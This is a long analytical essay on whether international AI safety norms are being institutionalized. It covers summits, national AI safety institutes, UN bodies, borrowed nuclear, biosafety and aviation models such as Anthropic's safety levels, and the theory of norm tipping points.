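Most norms have to become part of specific rules and organizations before they reach a tipping point, a step known as institutionalization. Institutionalization defines what counts as a violation and gives the norm's supporters a procedure for coordinating disapproval and any sanctions. After the Gulf War of 1991, institutions governing chemical and biological weapons helped states coordinate sanctions on Iraq and run intrusive inspections there.

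AI norms probably need international institutions more than women's suffrage did, because it is harder for an outsider to see whether a company has tested a model properly than whether a country lets women vote. Suffrage did not depend on such institutions to spread. The first intergovernmental agency for women's issues, founded in 1928, covered only the Americas, and suffrage spread in much the same way elsewhere.

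| Platform | Who takes part | What it produces | What it can ask of companies | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit series | Leaders, ministers and company executives, with some researchers and campaigners | Declarations, pledges and new projects | Voluntary promises | Whatever the host keeps off the agenda |
| Safety institutes and their network | Government scientists and engineers | Tests of models, research and advice on testing | Access to models, mostly by consent | Harms that are hard to test for |
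| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts, with advisers from about 30 governments | Reviews of the evidence | Nothing | Recommendations, and AI that is not general-purpose |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel, and all 193 member states in the Dialogue | Scientific assessments and summaries of governments' views | Nothing directly | Military AI, and subjects on which governments cannot agree |

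### Summits without a secretariat

Critics say the summits are a weak platform because the host changes each time and there is no secretariat. What happened after the Bletchley Park summit supports their view. Governments and leading companies agreed there that governments should be able to test new models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the following year, a committee of British MPs found that some developers had not given the British institute access to their models. The committee asked the next government to identify any that had refused. The summits had nobody responsible for deciding how much access was enough or organizing a response when a company gave less.

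Defenders of the summits reply that the meetings brought in leaders and companies that standing bodies had not. This is true of Bletchley Park, whose participants included governments, leading AI companies, civil society groups and researchers, according to UNRIC's *Secretary-General*. The G7 lacks China, and the UN and the OECD are organizations of states. A secretariat would not have guaranteed the summits' success. The Global Partnership on AI had one at the OECD, and the summits still overtook it.

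The summits also created bodies with their own staff, including the first institutes and the team behind the scientific report. The founding statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) builds on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit. The record suggests that rotating summits are useful for starting institutions but poorly suited to making sure promises are kept. Work that governments handed to permanent staff has mostly continued, while the agreement on access depended on each company's goodwill.

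In November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that issued the Paris Call, a set of principles on AI safety and security. He later argued that companies should have to accept the principles to get access to markets, according to allAfrica. This would give the summit text more force, but a regulator would have to enforce it because a summit can't keep a company out of a market.

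### The spread of the safety institutes

After the first two institutes in November 2023, Japan founded one in February 2024. By October 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted similar bodies in seven jurisdictions, including the EU, Singapore, France and Canada. The network began that November with those seven plus Australia, Kenya and South Korea. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same ten members at the end of 2025. China and India have set up bodies outside the network, which brings the total to at least twelve. This count is generous because some members had not yet built an institute when the network was founded, so its founding statement also refers to "government mandated offices".

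Araujo and colleagues call the institutes perhaps the first model of AI governance that different governments have copied. The British, American and Japanese institutes all grew out of the preparations for the Bletchley Park summit. The institutes are technical bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. They mainly evaluate AI models, giving each one many tasks to find out, for example, whether it can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They also do research, help write standards, and work with companies and with one another.

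The safety institutes' budgets differ a lot. In 2024 the British institute had about £100 million to last until 2030, the Canadian one had C$50 million, and the American one had $10 million for a year and around a dozen staff. Araujo and colleagues found no clear figure for Japan or France. Britain's lead has since grown. In October 2026 the government promised its institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

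The American institute has a weaker legal basis. In June 2026 a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to put it into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Until Congress passes such a law, a president can reorganize the institute at will.

### What the institutes can ask of companies

Only the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, combines testing with regulatory powers. The British institute is a directorate of a government department. In 2025, members of both houses of Parliament asked whether it would get legal powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, and Lloyd (2025), in a later answer with the same title, replied for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems. Lloyd described the institute's job as research.

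Companies have nevertheless cooperated more than the MPs' 2024 complaint would suggest. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

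This access is valuable, but companies grant it voluntarily. Experts who met in Brussels to discuss outside testing found that arrangements depend largely on private companies and that there is no shared definition of access, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*. The US government can also restrict access. In the same Lords debate, a peer complained that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and Fable unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. A similar order could shut out foreign institutes.

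Models with downloadable weights are a partial exception, because an institute can test them without the developer's permission. The British AI Security Institute has compared the hacking abilities of open Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of the best closed models. It found that the open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute can therefore gather evidence about Chinese developers outside its network, though it can't make them change anything.

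Like the World Bank, the institutes hire from certain professions, and their staff have a similar blind spot. Researchers can test whether a model writes working malware, but it is much harder to test whether AI will concentrate wealth or put people out of work. Critics cited by Araujo and colleagues worry that the institutes neglect fairness, bias and national competitiveness, and may duplicate the work of existing standards bodies.

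The critics also say that closeness to companies may make the institutes less impartial. This is a reasonable worry, since an institute that publishes a harsh verdict might not get the company's next model in time. Money could add to the problem. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute, is due to get up to £200 million in free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, nearly as much as the £220 million promised to the institute in the two figures above.

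The institutes have no legal powers, so their influence comes mostly from expertise, but it can reach high levels of government. Burnham supported his call for a G20 agreement with a letter from the British institute. The letter said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The ecologists in the Mediterranean study worked in much the same way, from inside agencies that governments had created for them.

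The institute has given Parliament less attention. In September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### New names and a narrower purpose

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, days after the Paris summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had already put both safety and security in scope, but the renamed institute had a narrower purpose. The government told Parliament in a letter that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and leave bias and discrimination to others. The letter also gave it a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticized a new partnership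 with the defense ministry's laboratory as a turn toward military and national security uses of AI.

The United States renamed its AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. The international network of these institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) noted, and Britain became its coordinator.

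The norm that governments should be able to test advanced models has survived well. Britain has spent more on testing since its institute was renamed. The American case is stronger evidence, because an administration that disliked the word "safety" kept its institute anyway. The idea that such a body should examine a wide range of harms has lost ground, at least in Britain.

A third rule, that governments should share what they find, is weakening in the United States. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American center is "tiny", has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its director had resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials had also asked staff to report informally to a White House office, raising concerns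 about the center's independence.

The fact that governments have kept testing models is also rather weak evidence for a norm. A government may test models because it wants to know whether they could be used against it, whether or not other governments approve. This motive makes testing harder to abolish, but it also gives governments a reason to keep the results secret. That may help explain why the network concentrates on methods, which its members can share without revealing what they have found. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a document of best practice that the members worked on at a meeting in Seoul. Common methods are still useful, because if two institutes measure the same danger in different ways, a company can quote whichever result it prefers.

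### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has no power over companies and is not meant to have any. An interim edition came out before the Seoul summit in 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. About 100 experts contribute to each full edition under Yoshua Bengio. Some 30 governments, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. This makes the report quicker to produce and more independent than the main reports on climate change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. But it also makes the report easier for governments to disown, because they have not approved the text.

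The report covers general-purpose AI, so it largely leaves out specialized systems such as facial recognition. It relies mostly on published evidence, so companies control much of what the experts can know about the newest models. The first full edition described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may impose unnecessary rules if they act early but may be too late if they wait for proof.

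A shared account of the facts makes it harder for a minister to dismiss a risk as science fiction. But Finnemore and Sikkink point out that a norm entrepreneur's ultimate goal is to challenge whether something is good or appropriate, not whether it is true. A review that makes no recommendations can establish that tests before release miss some dangerous abilities, but someone else has to argue that a responsible company would therefore wait.

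### The UN's panel and Global Dialogue

The UN's scientific panel does a similar job for a larger audience. In June 2026 it warned that AI could do catastrophic harm, with or without deliberate misuse (UNRIC, *From AI to 'killer robots'*, 2026). Its broader membership also raises subjects that a group focused on frontier risks might neglect. A brief it published in November recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages, since models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

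The Global Dialogue has the widest membership of the four platforms. The summits brought in powerful countries, but the UN has done far more to include the others. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Dialogue's first session, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

Wide membership slows agreement. The Dialogue's first co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, finished their work in September with an 18-page summary. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that inclusiveness gives the process legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than what every member already accepts. Protecting children from AI stood out among the recurring themes. It is an important subject that no government wants to be seen opposing, whereas limits on frontier models are much more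 divisive.

The UN also has more leverage over weak states than powerful ones, but most weak states have no frontier AI company to regulate. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that organizations like the UN and the World Bank can put pressure on weak or developing states, while organizations dealing with powerful states have to persuade them. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, has proposed that weak states use their position as customers. She wants a "kill switch", a right to cut off an AI model in an emergency, to be a condition of buying it. Barbados is too small a market to insist on this alone, but a large group of buyers might be able to.

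### Guterres's call for a framework

On November 23, 2026, at a summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown, Guterres called on governments to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" and to develop it within a year. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford these measures, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must also extend to the companies that build AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

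On paper this is the most ambitious attempt so far to institutionalize AI safety norms. Common testing methods would help to define a violation, and independent oversight would make someone responsible for detecting it. But the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the meeting that the framework is "not a treaty" and "not regulation". Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes him as saying that countries could use it to build their own safety infrastructure. That would help many of them, since Gill noted that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. The framework would not by itself settle who responds when an American or Chinese company ignores the shared measures.

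The timetable is also tight. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline. The Dialogue next meets in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, and its new co-chairs are supposed to work toward common understandings on priority subjects. They will need the United States to at least acquiesce, and it spoke against the project before the Dialogue began.

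## Borrowing authority from nuclear, biological and aviation rules

In 2023 Guterres called for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. This was a stronger proposal than the framework he put forward in 2026. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists him and the Pope among those who called for such an agency. People who propose AI rules often point to older rules in other fields. This spares them some of the argument, because most listeners already accept that someone should inspect reactors, contain dangerous germs and certify airliners. Scholars of norms call this grafting, which means attaching a new norm to an established one so that it borrows the older norm's authority.

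### How gas became a kind of poison

The idea owes a lot to Richard Price's work on chemical weapons. Europeans considered poison a dishonorable way to kill long before gas shells existed. Price's *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1995) shows how settled this view was by the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907, where governments wrote down laws of war. Delegates banned poison without controversy or much discussion, and saw no need to give a reason. According to one study Price cites, medieval kings disliked poison because their rivals kept using it on them.

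Delegates debated gas shells separately, although nobody had developed them yet. If they had thought gas was obviously a poison, the article on poison would have covered it. Most governments agreed not to fire shells whose only purpose was to spread harmful gas, but the United States refused at both conferences. One of its delegates, the naval officer Alfred Mahan, saw no reason to object more to choking sailors with gas than to drowning them with a torpedo. Even then, a member of the American delegation noticed a tendency to "attach odium" to the delegation's position.

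Advocates therefore had to establish that gas counted as poison. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which followed the gas attacks of the First World War, banned "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and so classed gas with poison. The limits of this category remained disputed. In Vietnam, the United States used riot-control agents and defoliants but maintained that this was not chemical warfare.

The link to poison only partly explains the taboo on chemical weapons. Price (2013) writes that a key reason for the 1925 ban was fear of gas attacks on cities from the air. Past restraint also strengthened the taboo. During a US Senate hearing on Iraq's use of chemical weapons, someone remarked that they must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used them in the war, though nobody in the room knew why Germany had held back.

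Price also argues that the taboo, by singling out gas, has made other weapons seem "conventional" and therefore more acceptable. In Syria, about 100,000 deaths from conventional weapons did not move any country to serious action, while a gas attack that killed about 1,400 people did. Price would still keep the taboo, since he sees no sign that governments would have done more about the other deaths without it.

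AI rules modeled on weapons of mass destruction may have a similar drawback. If the reason to regulate AI is the risk of catastrophe, a biased hiring system can start to seem less in need of rules, as conventional weapons can beside nuclear ones. Britain's institute left work on bias to others when it changed its name, though nobody can show that the nuclear comparison was the reason.

### Moral weight, institutions and practices

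People working on AI governance can borrow moral weight, an institutional model or a technical practice from an older field. The 2023 statement that listed extinction from AI alongside nuclear war borrowed only moral weight. A proposal for an "IAEA for AI" borrows an institutional model. A company that writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, borrows a technical practice from industries such as nuclear power.

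Distinguishing these is useful because they succeed in different ways. Moral weight has transferred if people disapprove of the new thing as they did of the old one. An institutional model has transferred if governments set up and fund the institution. A practice has transferred if engineers or regulators use it, whatever they think of its origin.

### Inspectors for AI

Nuclear inspection works because nuclear material is countable. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and the IAEA checks the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy they must be able to detect.

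In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested an agency of this kind for AI. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the early proposals drew criticism partly because they had little substance, and he tries to develop the idea further. His International AI Agency would have the same three jobs as the IAEA: setting safeguard standards, monitoring compliance and spreading the technology's benefits. It would grow out of the safety institutes' shared tests, later compare what companies publish with what independent testers find, and eventually inspect data centers. A companion treaty would fill the role of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) by stopping exports of the most advanced AI chips to countries whose rules the agency had not certified.

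Chips take the place of uranium in this plan, and in one respect they are a better chokepoint. Belfield notes that the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Monitoring also need not be very intrusive. An auditor could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data center, and a late response might mean the chip was busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use but not what it was computing.

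The nuclear comparison becomes much weaker once training ends. A model's weights can be copied without removing the original, so their theft doesn't leave a gap in the accounts as stolen plutonium would. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a similar point by Sastry and colleagues, that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

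Belfield's plan also assumes that the largest training runs will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power and electricity. He expected that by 2030 they might use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's training did and draw about five gigawatts of electricity. He accepts that the plan would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, let developers manage with less.

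Some critics call AI intangible software. He replies that the finished model may be intangible but training it is not. This is right about training but doesn't help with copied weights. Others call the IAEA a failure, and he answers that most assessments find it remarkably successful. The agency has 178 member states. Its safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and they took decades to become as intrusive as they are now.

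The remaining criticism is that governments don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons. Belfield sees a good deal of agreement that frontier AI could threaten national security, and expects tests to supply evidence on the rest. But agreement about the danger was not enough even for nuclear weapons. In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which failed to put dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. In a study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. A treaty that withholds chips from outsiders would invite the same complaint from China, because American companies design most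 of the best chips.

### What 43 studies make of the nuclear comparison

Hatz's review is the fullest survey of this literature. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for work in English, screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and then followed up the reference lists. Hatz included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, defined broadly enough to include Cold War arms races. Hatz excluded works that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons. The review covers the 43 works that remained.

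The works fall into four groups by the problem they address.

- **The early years of a technology.** Ord finds that Soviet spies got through even the Manhattan Project's security, and concludes that developers shouldn't leave safety work until just before they build powerful AI in the hope that secrecy will buy them time.
- **Rivalry between states.** Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any one country from trying to dominate through superintelligence. Stafford and colleagues model a technology race and find that investment in safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.
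- **International institutions and agreements.** This group includes the proposals for an IAEA for AI.
- **Safety rules within a country.** These works draw on the regulation of nuclear power, for instance the principle that a developer must show that certain risks stay below a set threshold. Hatz finds this group fairly optimistic.

The idea of an IAEA for AI attracts the most criticism, often from people who also see some merit in it. Critics point out that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, that software is diffuse and changes quickly, and that AI may develop faster than an institution can respond. They add that private companies lead in AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start, and that no event has united governments on AI as Hiroshima did on nuclear weapons. Many would combine parts of several institutions instead of copying one.

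Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even where the fields differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic problems and helps them anticipate what won't work. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since serious people once proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt.

Hatz's selection criteria probably favored this conclusion. To qualify, a work had to study a nuclear case and derive recommendations from it, which someone who thinks nuclear history has nothing to teach AI is unlikely to do. The 43 works are therefore mostly by people who already found the comparison worth pursuing, though Hatz does discuss skeptics' objections. The review is also limited to what researchers propose, not what governments adopt.

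### Asilomar and controls on dangerous research

Biology's best-known contribution is the pause that began in July 1974, when a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched its estimated danger. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976 and made following them a condition of its grants.

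The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, deliberately evoked this history. In 2017 it held a conference at the same place and published 23 "Asilomar AI Principles". In March 2023 it cited those principles in an open letter and asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies before, but no leading company stopped.

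The scientists' moral authority transferred to AI more easily than the conditions that made the first pause work. Berg's group asked a fairly small number of researchers to give up a few experiments for some months. Many of them depended on the same public funder, which could later enforce the rules, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed. AI companies pay for their own research and fall behind competitors if they stop. The organizers of the 1975 meeting also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This made agreement easier, but it is the same kind of narrowing Price describes.

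Later controls on dangerous biology also work largely through public funding. In 2012, after two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets, the US government began requiring extra review of federally funded research that combined any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins with any of seven kinds of experiment. From 2014 to 2017, it paused funding for some research that could make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous.

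Belfield would like regulators to approve the largest AI training runs in advance, as they do for some high-risk biological experiments. But a biologist can name the virus and describe the experiment beforehand, while AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Governments have therefore used computing power as a stand-in for danger because it is easy to measure, although it is a much cruder guide than a list of pathogens.

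### From biosafety levels to capability thresholds

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the four biosafety levels in American laboratory guidance, and the borrowed practice has changed in use. In laboratories, Level 1 is for microbes that don't usually make healthy adults ill, and requires little more than a bench and a sink. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, and requires filtered air and either sealed suits or sealed cabinets. A laboratory chooses a level based on the organism and the work it plans to do with it.

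Anthropic (2023) described its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as "modeled loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels. The ASLs were the core of its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which credited the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the evaluation group ARC Evals with developing the general approach. The policy dealt with catastrophes caused directly by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

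| Level | What the model can do | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could lead to catastrophe, for example a system that only plays chess | None |
| ASL-2, which included Claude 2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be useful | Protection against opportunistic thieves, and tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without help | Security that criminals are unlikely to defeat, and intensive expert testing before release |
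| ASL-4 and above | Left for later | Left for later |

Each level adds precautions to those of the level below, as in a biological laboratory. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to become more capable than its security measures could handle.

Containment carries over fairly well, since a company can secure model weights much as a laboratory secures a virus. But AI companies also sell the public access to their models, which laboratories don't do with viruses. Anthropic therefore needed precautions for models in use, such as filters and rules against misuse, and the laboratory safety levels were little help with these.

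Anthropic also pointed out that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while the higher ASLs were for systems nobody had built. The company called this "building the airplane while flying it" and committed to defining ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

"ASL" was also an ambiguous term. It was supposed to mean a set of precautions, but Anthropic also used it for models, as in "an ASL-3 model". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defined the levels as technical and operational measures only. According to the changelog of the policy's July 2026 edition, the 2024 version introduced "Capability Thresholds" as a separate term for the abilities that call for stronger measures. The 2024 version also added a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI development. It turned the ability to replicate, which had been enough for ASL-3 in 2023, into a checkpoint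 that prompted more tests.

The 2024 version also replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This approach drew on safety cases, which operators of nuclear power plants have to make, so a practice familiar from nuclear regulation partly replaced one from biology. But nuclear operators have to convince a regulator, whereas Anthropic wrote this requirement for itself.

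Governments were already using similar language. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers said they planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also wanted to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. The companies' commitments called for thresholds too. The ministers' passage does not mention laboratories. Other companies also left out the reference to biology but kept the idea of levels. OpenAI graded risks from low to critical, and Google DeepMind wrote of "critical capability levels".

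Britain had asked leading companies for policies of this kind before the Bletchley Park summit, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit for them. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI, confirms that Anthropic was the first company to publish one. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, which it says helped lay the foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

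Anthropic has meanwhile moved further from the biological model. In February, after more than two years of using the policy, it announced a third version (Anthropic, 2026). It now uses ASLs only to describe the precautions around existing models. For future models, it has found lists of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to set out what sort of argument a developer should make about the risks.

This is a reasonable response to a technology that changes faster than viruses do, though it gives up much of the laboratory levels' appeal. An outsider can check whether a laboratory has an airlock, but needs expertise and access to the evidence to judge whether an argument about risk is good enough.

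### Certificates and accident reports

Aviation offers a model for common standards that don't require international inspectors in every company. The Chicago Convention of 1944 established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) explains that an expert commission supports ICAO's work on standards, and that more than 190 member states enforce them through national bodies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration. ICAO audits the member states' safety oversight. Enforcement still varies by country, partly because poorer countries have less money for it.

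Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization on similar lines in 2023. As Belfield explains, it would certify whole jurisdictions, whereas an agency like the IAEA would monitor particular companies and data centers. Under the proposal, member states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Aviation has a milder penalty. The United States does not let airlines add US flights if their home country's oversight falls below ICAO standards.

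The model also has support in China. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with one Chinese co-lead and one based in Britain, recommends learning from ICAO and its maritime counterpart about common standards, liability and tracing the causes of accidents. It warns that AI governance cannot simply copy any existing institution, because AI's risks spread further and have less clear boundaries.

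Aviation's incident reporting is easier to borrow than ICAO itself. Under ICAO's rules, accident investigators look for causes without assigning blame. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which cannot revoke their licenses. Hatz reviews Ortega's proposal that AI developers decide in advance which events they will have to report, to avoid arguments over definitions after something goes wrong. The EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models both require developers to report serious incidents.

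Airlines have strong reasons to cooperate on safety. A crash frightens passengers of every airline, and a plane is of little use for international travel if other countries won't let it land. An AI company may suffer when a rival's model does something alarming, because governments might then regulate all AI companies, but it may also win over the rival's customers. It can sell its model in most countries without a certificate.

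Aviation also has agreed measures of harm, such as deaths per million flights. For AI, the World Internet Conference reports that incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD database that relies on news reports, so some of the increase may come from greater interest among journalists. The incidents range from security failures to breaches of privacy, and nobody knows how many times AI was used, so a regulator could not tell from this total whether AI had become more dangerous per use.

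### Which grafts took hold

Technical practices have been adopted most successfully. Capability thresholds went from a company policy into the summit texts and then into law, and the law now requires incident reporting in several places. A company can adopt a practice on its own, and a legislature can then copy what companies already do.

So far, the ambitious institutions exist only in papers and speeches. No government has created an IAEA for AI, a chip treaty equivalent to the NPT, or a body that certifies countries in the way ICAO audits them. American export controls on chips look a little like nuclear export controls, but the United States has used them mainly to keep its lead over China. It has not made the offer Belfield wants, which is chips for any country that accepts inspections. Guterres's new framework also stops short of regulation.

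Schiff finds that AI governance most resembles climate governance, with shared goals, wide freedom for each country and little enforcement. He thinks a scientific panel like the one on climate change has gained the most traction among international models, followed by shared research and then IAEA-style monitoring. This fits the pattern, because a panel that only assesses evidence requires the leading countries and companies to give up very little.

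The successes are doubtful examples of grafting in Price's sense. The Geneva Protocol kept the word "poisonous", and with it the old disgust, but the ministers in Seoul adopted thresholds without the biology, so people who read their statement are unlikely to feel about an untested model as they would about an open flask of Ebola. Practices can spread simply because they are useful. The moral weight of the nuclear comparison has helped put extinction on the agenda, but it has not yet made people condemn a particular act by an AI developer as they condemn the use of gas.

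### Can the wrong analogy do harm?

Critics worry that a bad comparison will mislead policymakers. A government that compares AI to uranium may guard chips but overlook models that anyone can download. If it compares AI to the nuclear bomb, it may decide that it has to build it first, or it may hide its work. In a study of the 1940s that Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage an organization's deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs. Most scholars in the review reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, but people still often use it in popular discussion.

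Hatz replies that a loose comparison can still be useful. Finding out why nuclear inspection would fail for software is itself useful, and it has led some researchers to look at hardware instead. Policymakers already use the nuclear analogy, so it is better to examine it than to leave it to them.

This is a good defense of research on the analogy but a weaker one of using the analogy to persuade people, because grafting works best on those who don't examine it. The delegates at The Hague banned poison without discussing why, and the senators did not know why Germany had refrained from using gas. A minister who hears that AI is like nuclear weapons will probably remember the comparison and forget the list of differences.

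Borrowing a technical practice is less risky than borrowing a whole institution or a moral comparison. A government can require accident reports from AI companies without believing that AI is much like an airplane, and it can drop the requirement if the reports turn out to be useless. If developers learned to train dangerous models with few chips, a treaty built around chips would be far harder to undo than a reporting requirement.

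## Have AI norms reached a tipping point?

The number of states that have endorsed AI norms is a misleading test of whether those norms have reached a tipping point. In 2026, 90 states, almost half the members of the United Nations, endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms can tip once about a third of states have adopted them. The declaration passes that threshold, but the count is misleading mainly because the text contains almost nothing that a government or a company could violate. A better answer starts with what the theory predicts, which is less than people might assume, and how good the evidence for it is.

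### The two hypotheses

Finnemore and Sikkink propose two "tentative hypotheses" about when norms tip. One is that tipping "rarely occurs before one-third of the total states" have adopted the norm. The other is that tipping needs the support of at least some critical states, "without which the achievement of the substantive norm goal is compromised".

The one-third figure is a minimum, equal to 65 of the 193 UN members. Under the hypothesis, a norm with 20 adopters will probably not cascade yet, but one with 70 may or may not.

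The evidence is also thin. Finnemore and Sikkink refer to "empirical studies" but give figures only for women's suffrage and land mines, both of which were successful norms. Two successes can't show how often a norm reaches a third of states and then stalls. Measuring that would require listing the norms that governments once proposed and following all of them, including the forgotten ones. The treaty banning nuclear weapons, which well over a third of states voted for, may be a case of stalling. Any norm that goes from no adopters to nearly universal adoption must also pass a third on the way, so finding that a successful norm did so adds little evidence.

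The hypothesis about critical states is even less precise. Finnemore and Sikkink think French and British support for a ban in mid-1997 may have helped set off the land mine cascade because both countries produced mines, but they consider South Africa influential because of its moral stature under Nelson Mandela. The United States first supported the idea of a ban and later turned against the treaty, yet the norm cascaded anyway. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore accept that critical states need not be unanimous, but they don't say how many must agree.

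This makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. Its defenders can say that the other critical states were enough if a norm spreads without a major producer, or that the missing producer was essential if the norm stalls. To test the hypothesis fairly, researchers have to name the critical states in advance. For a norm about how companies develop the most capable AI models, the critical states are the United States and China, because most of those companies answer to one of these two governments. A norm against police use of facial recognition may have no critical states at all, because it works in any country that adopts it.

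### What the land mine figures count

Finnemore and Sikkink report that 60 states supported a ban on land mines by May 1997, and that 124 states "ratified" the Ottawa treaty that December. That many states can't have ratified it that month, because it only opened for signature on December 3. According to *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a page by Cambodia's mine clearance agency, CMAC, 122 governments signed it that month.

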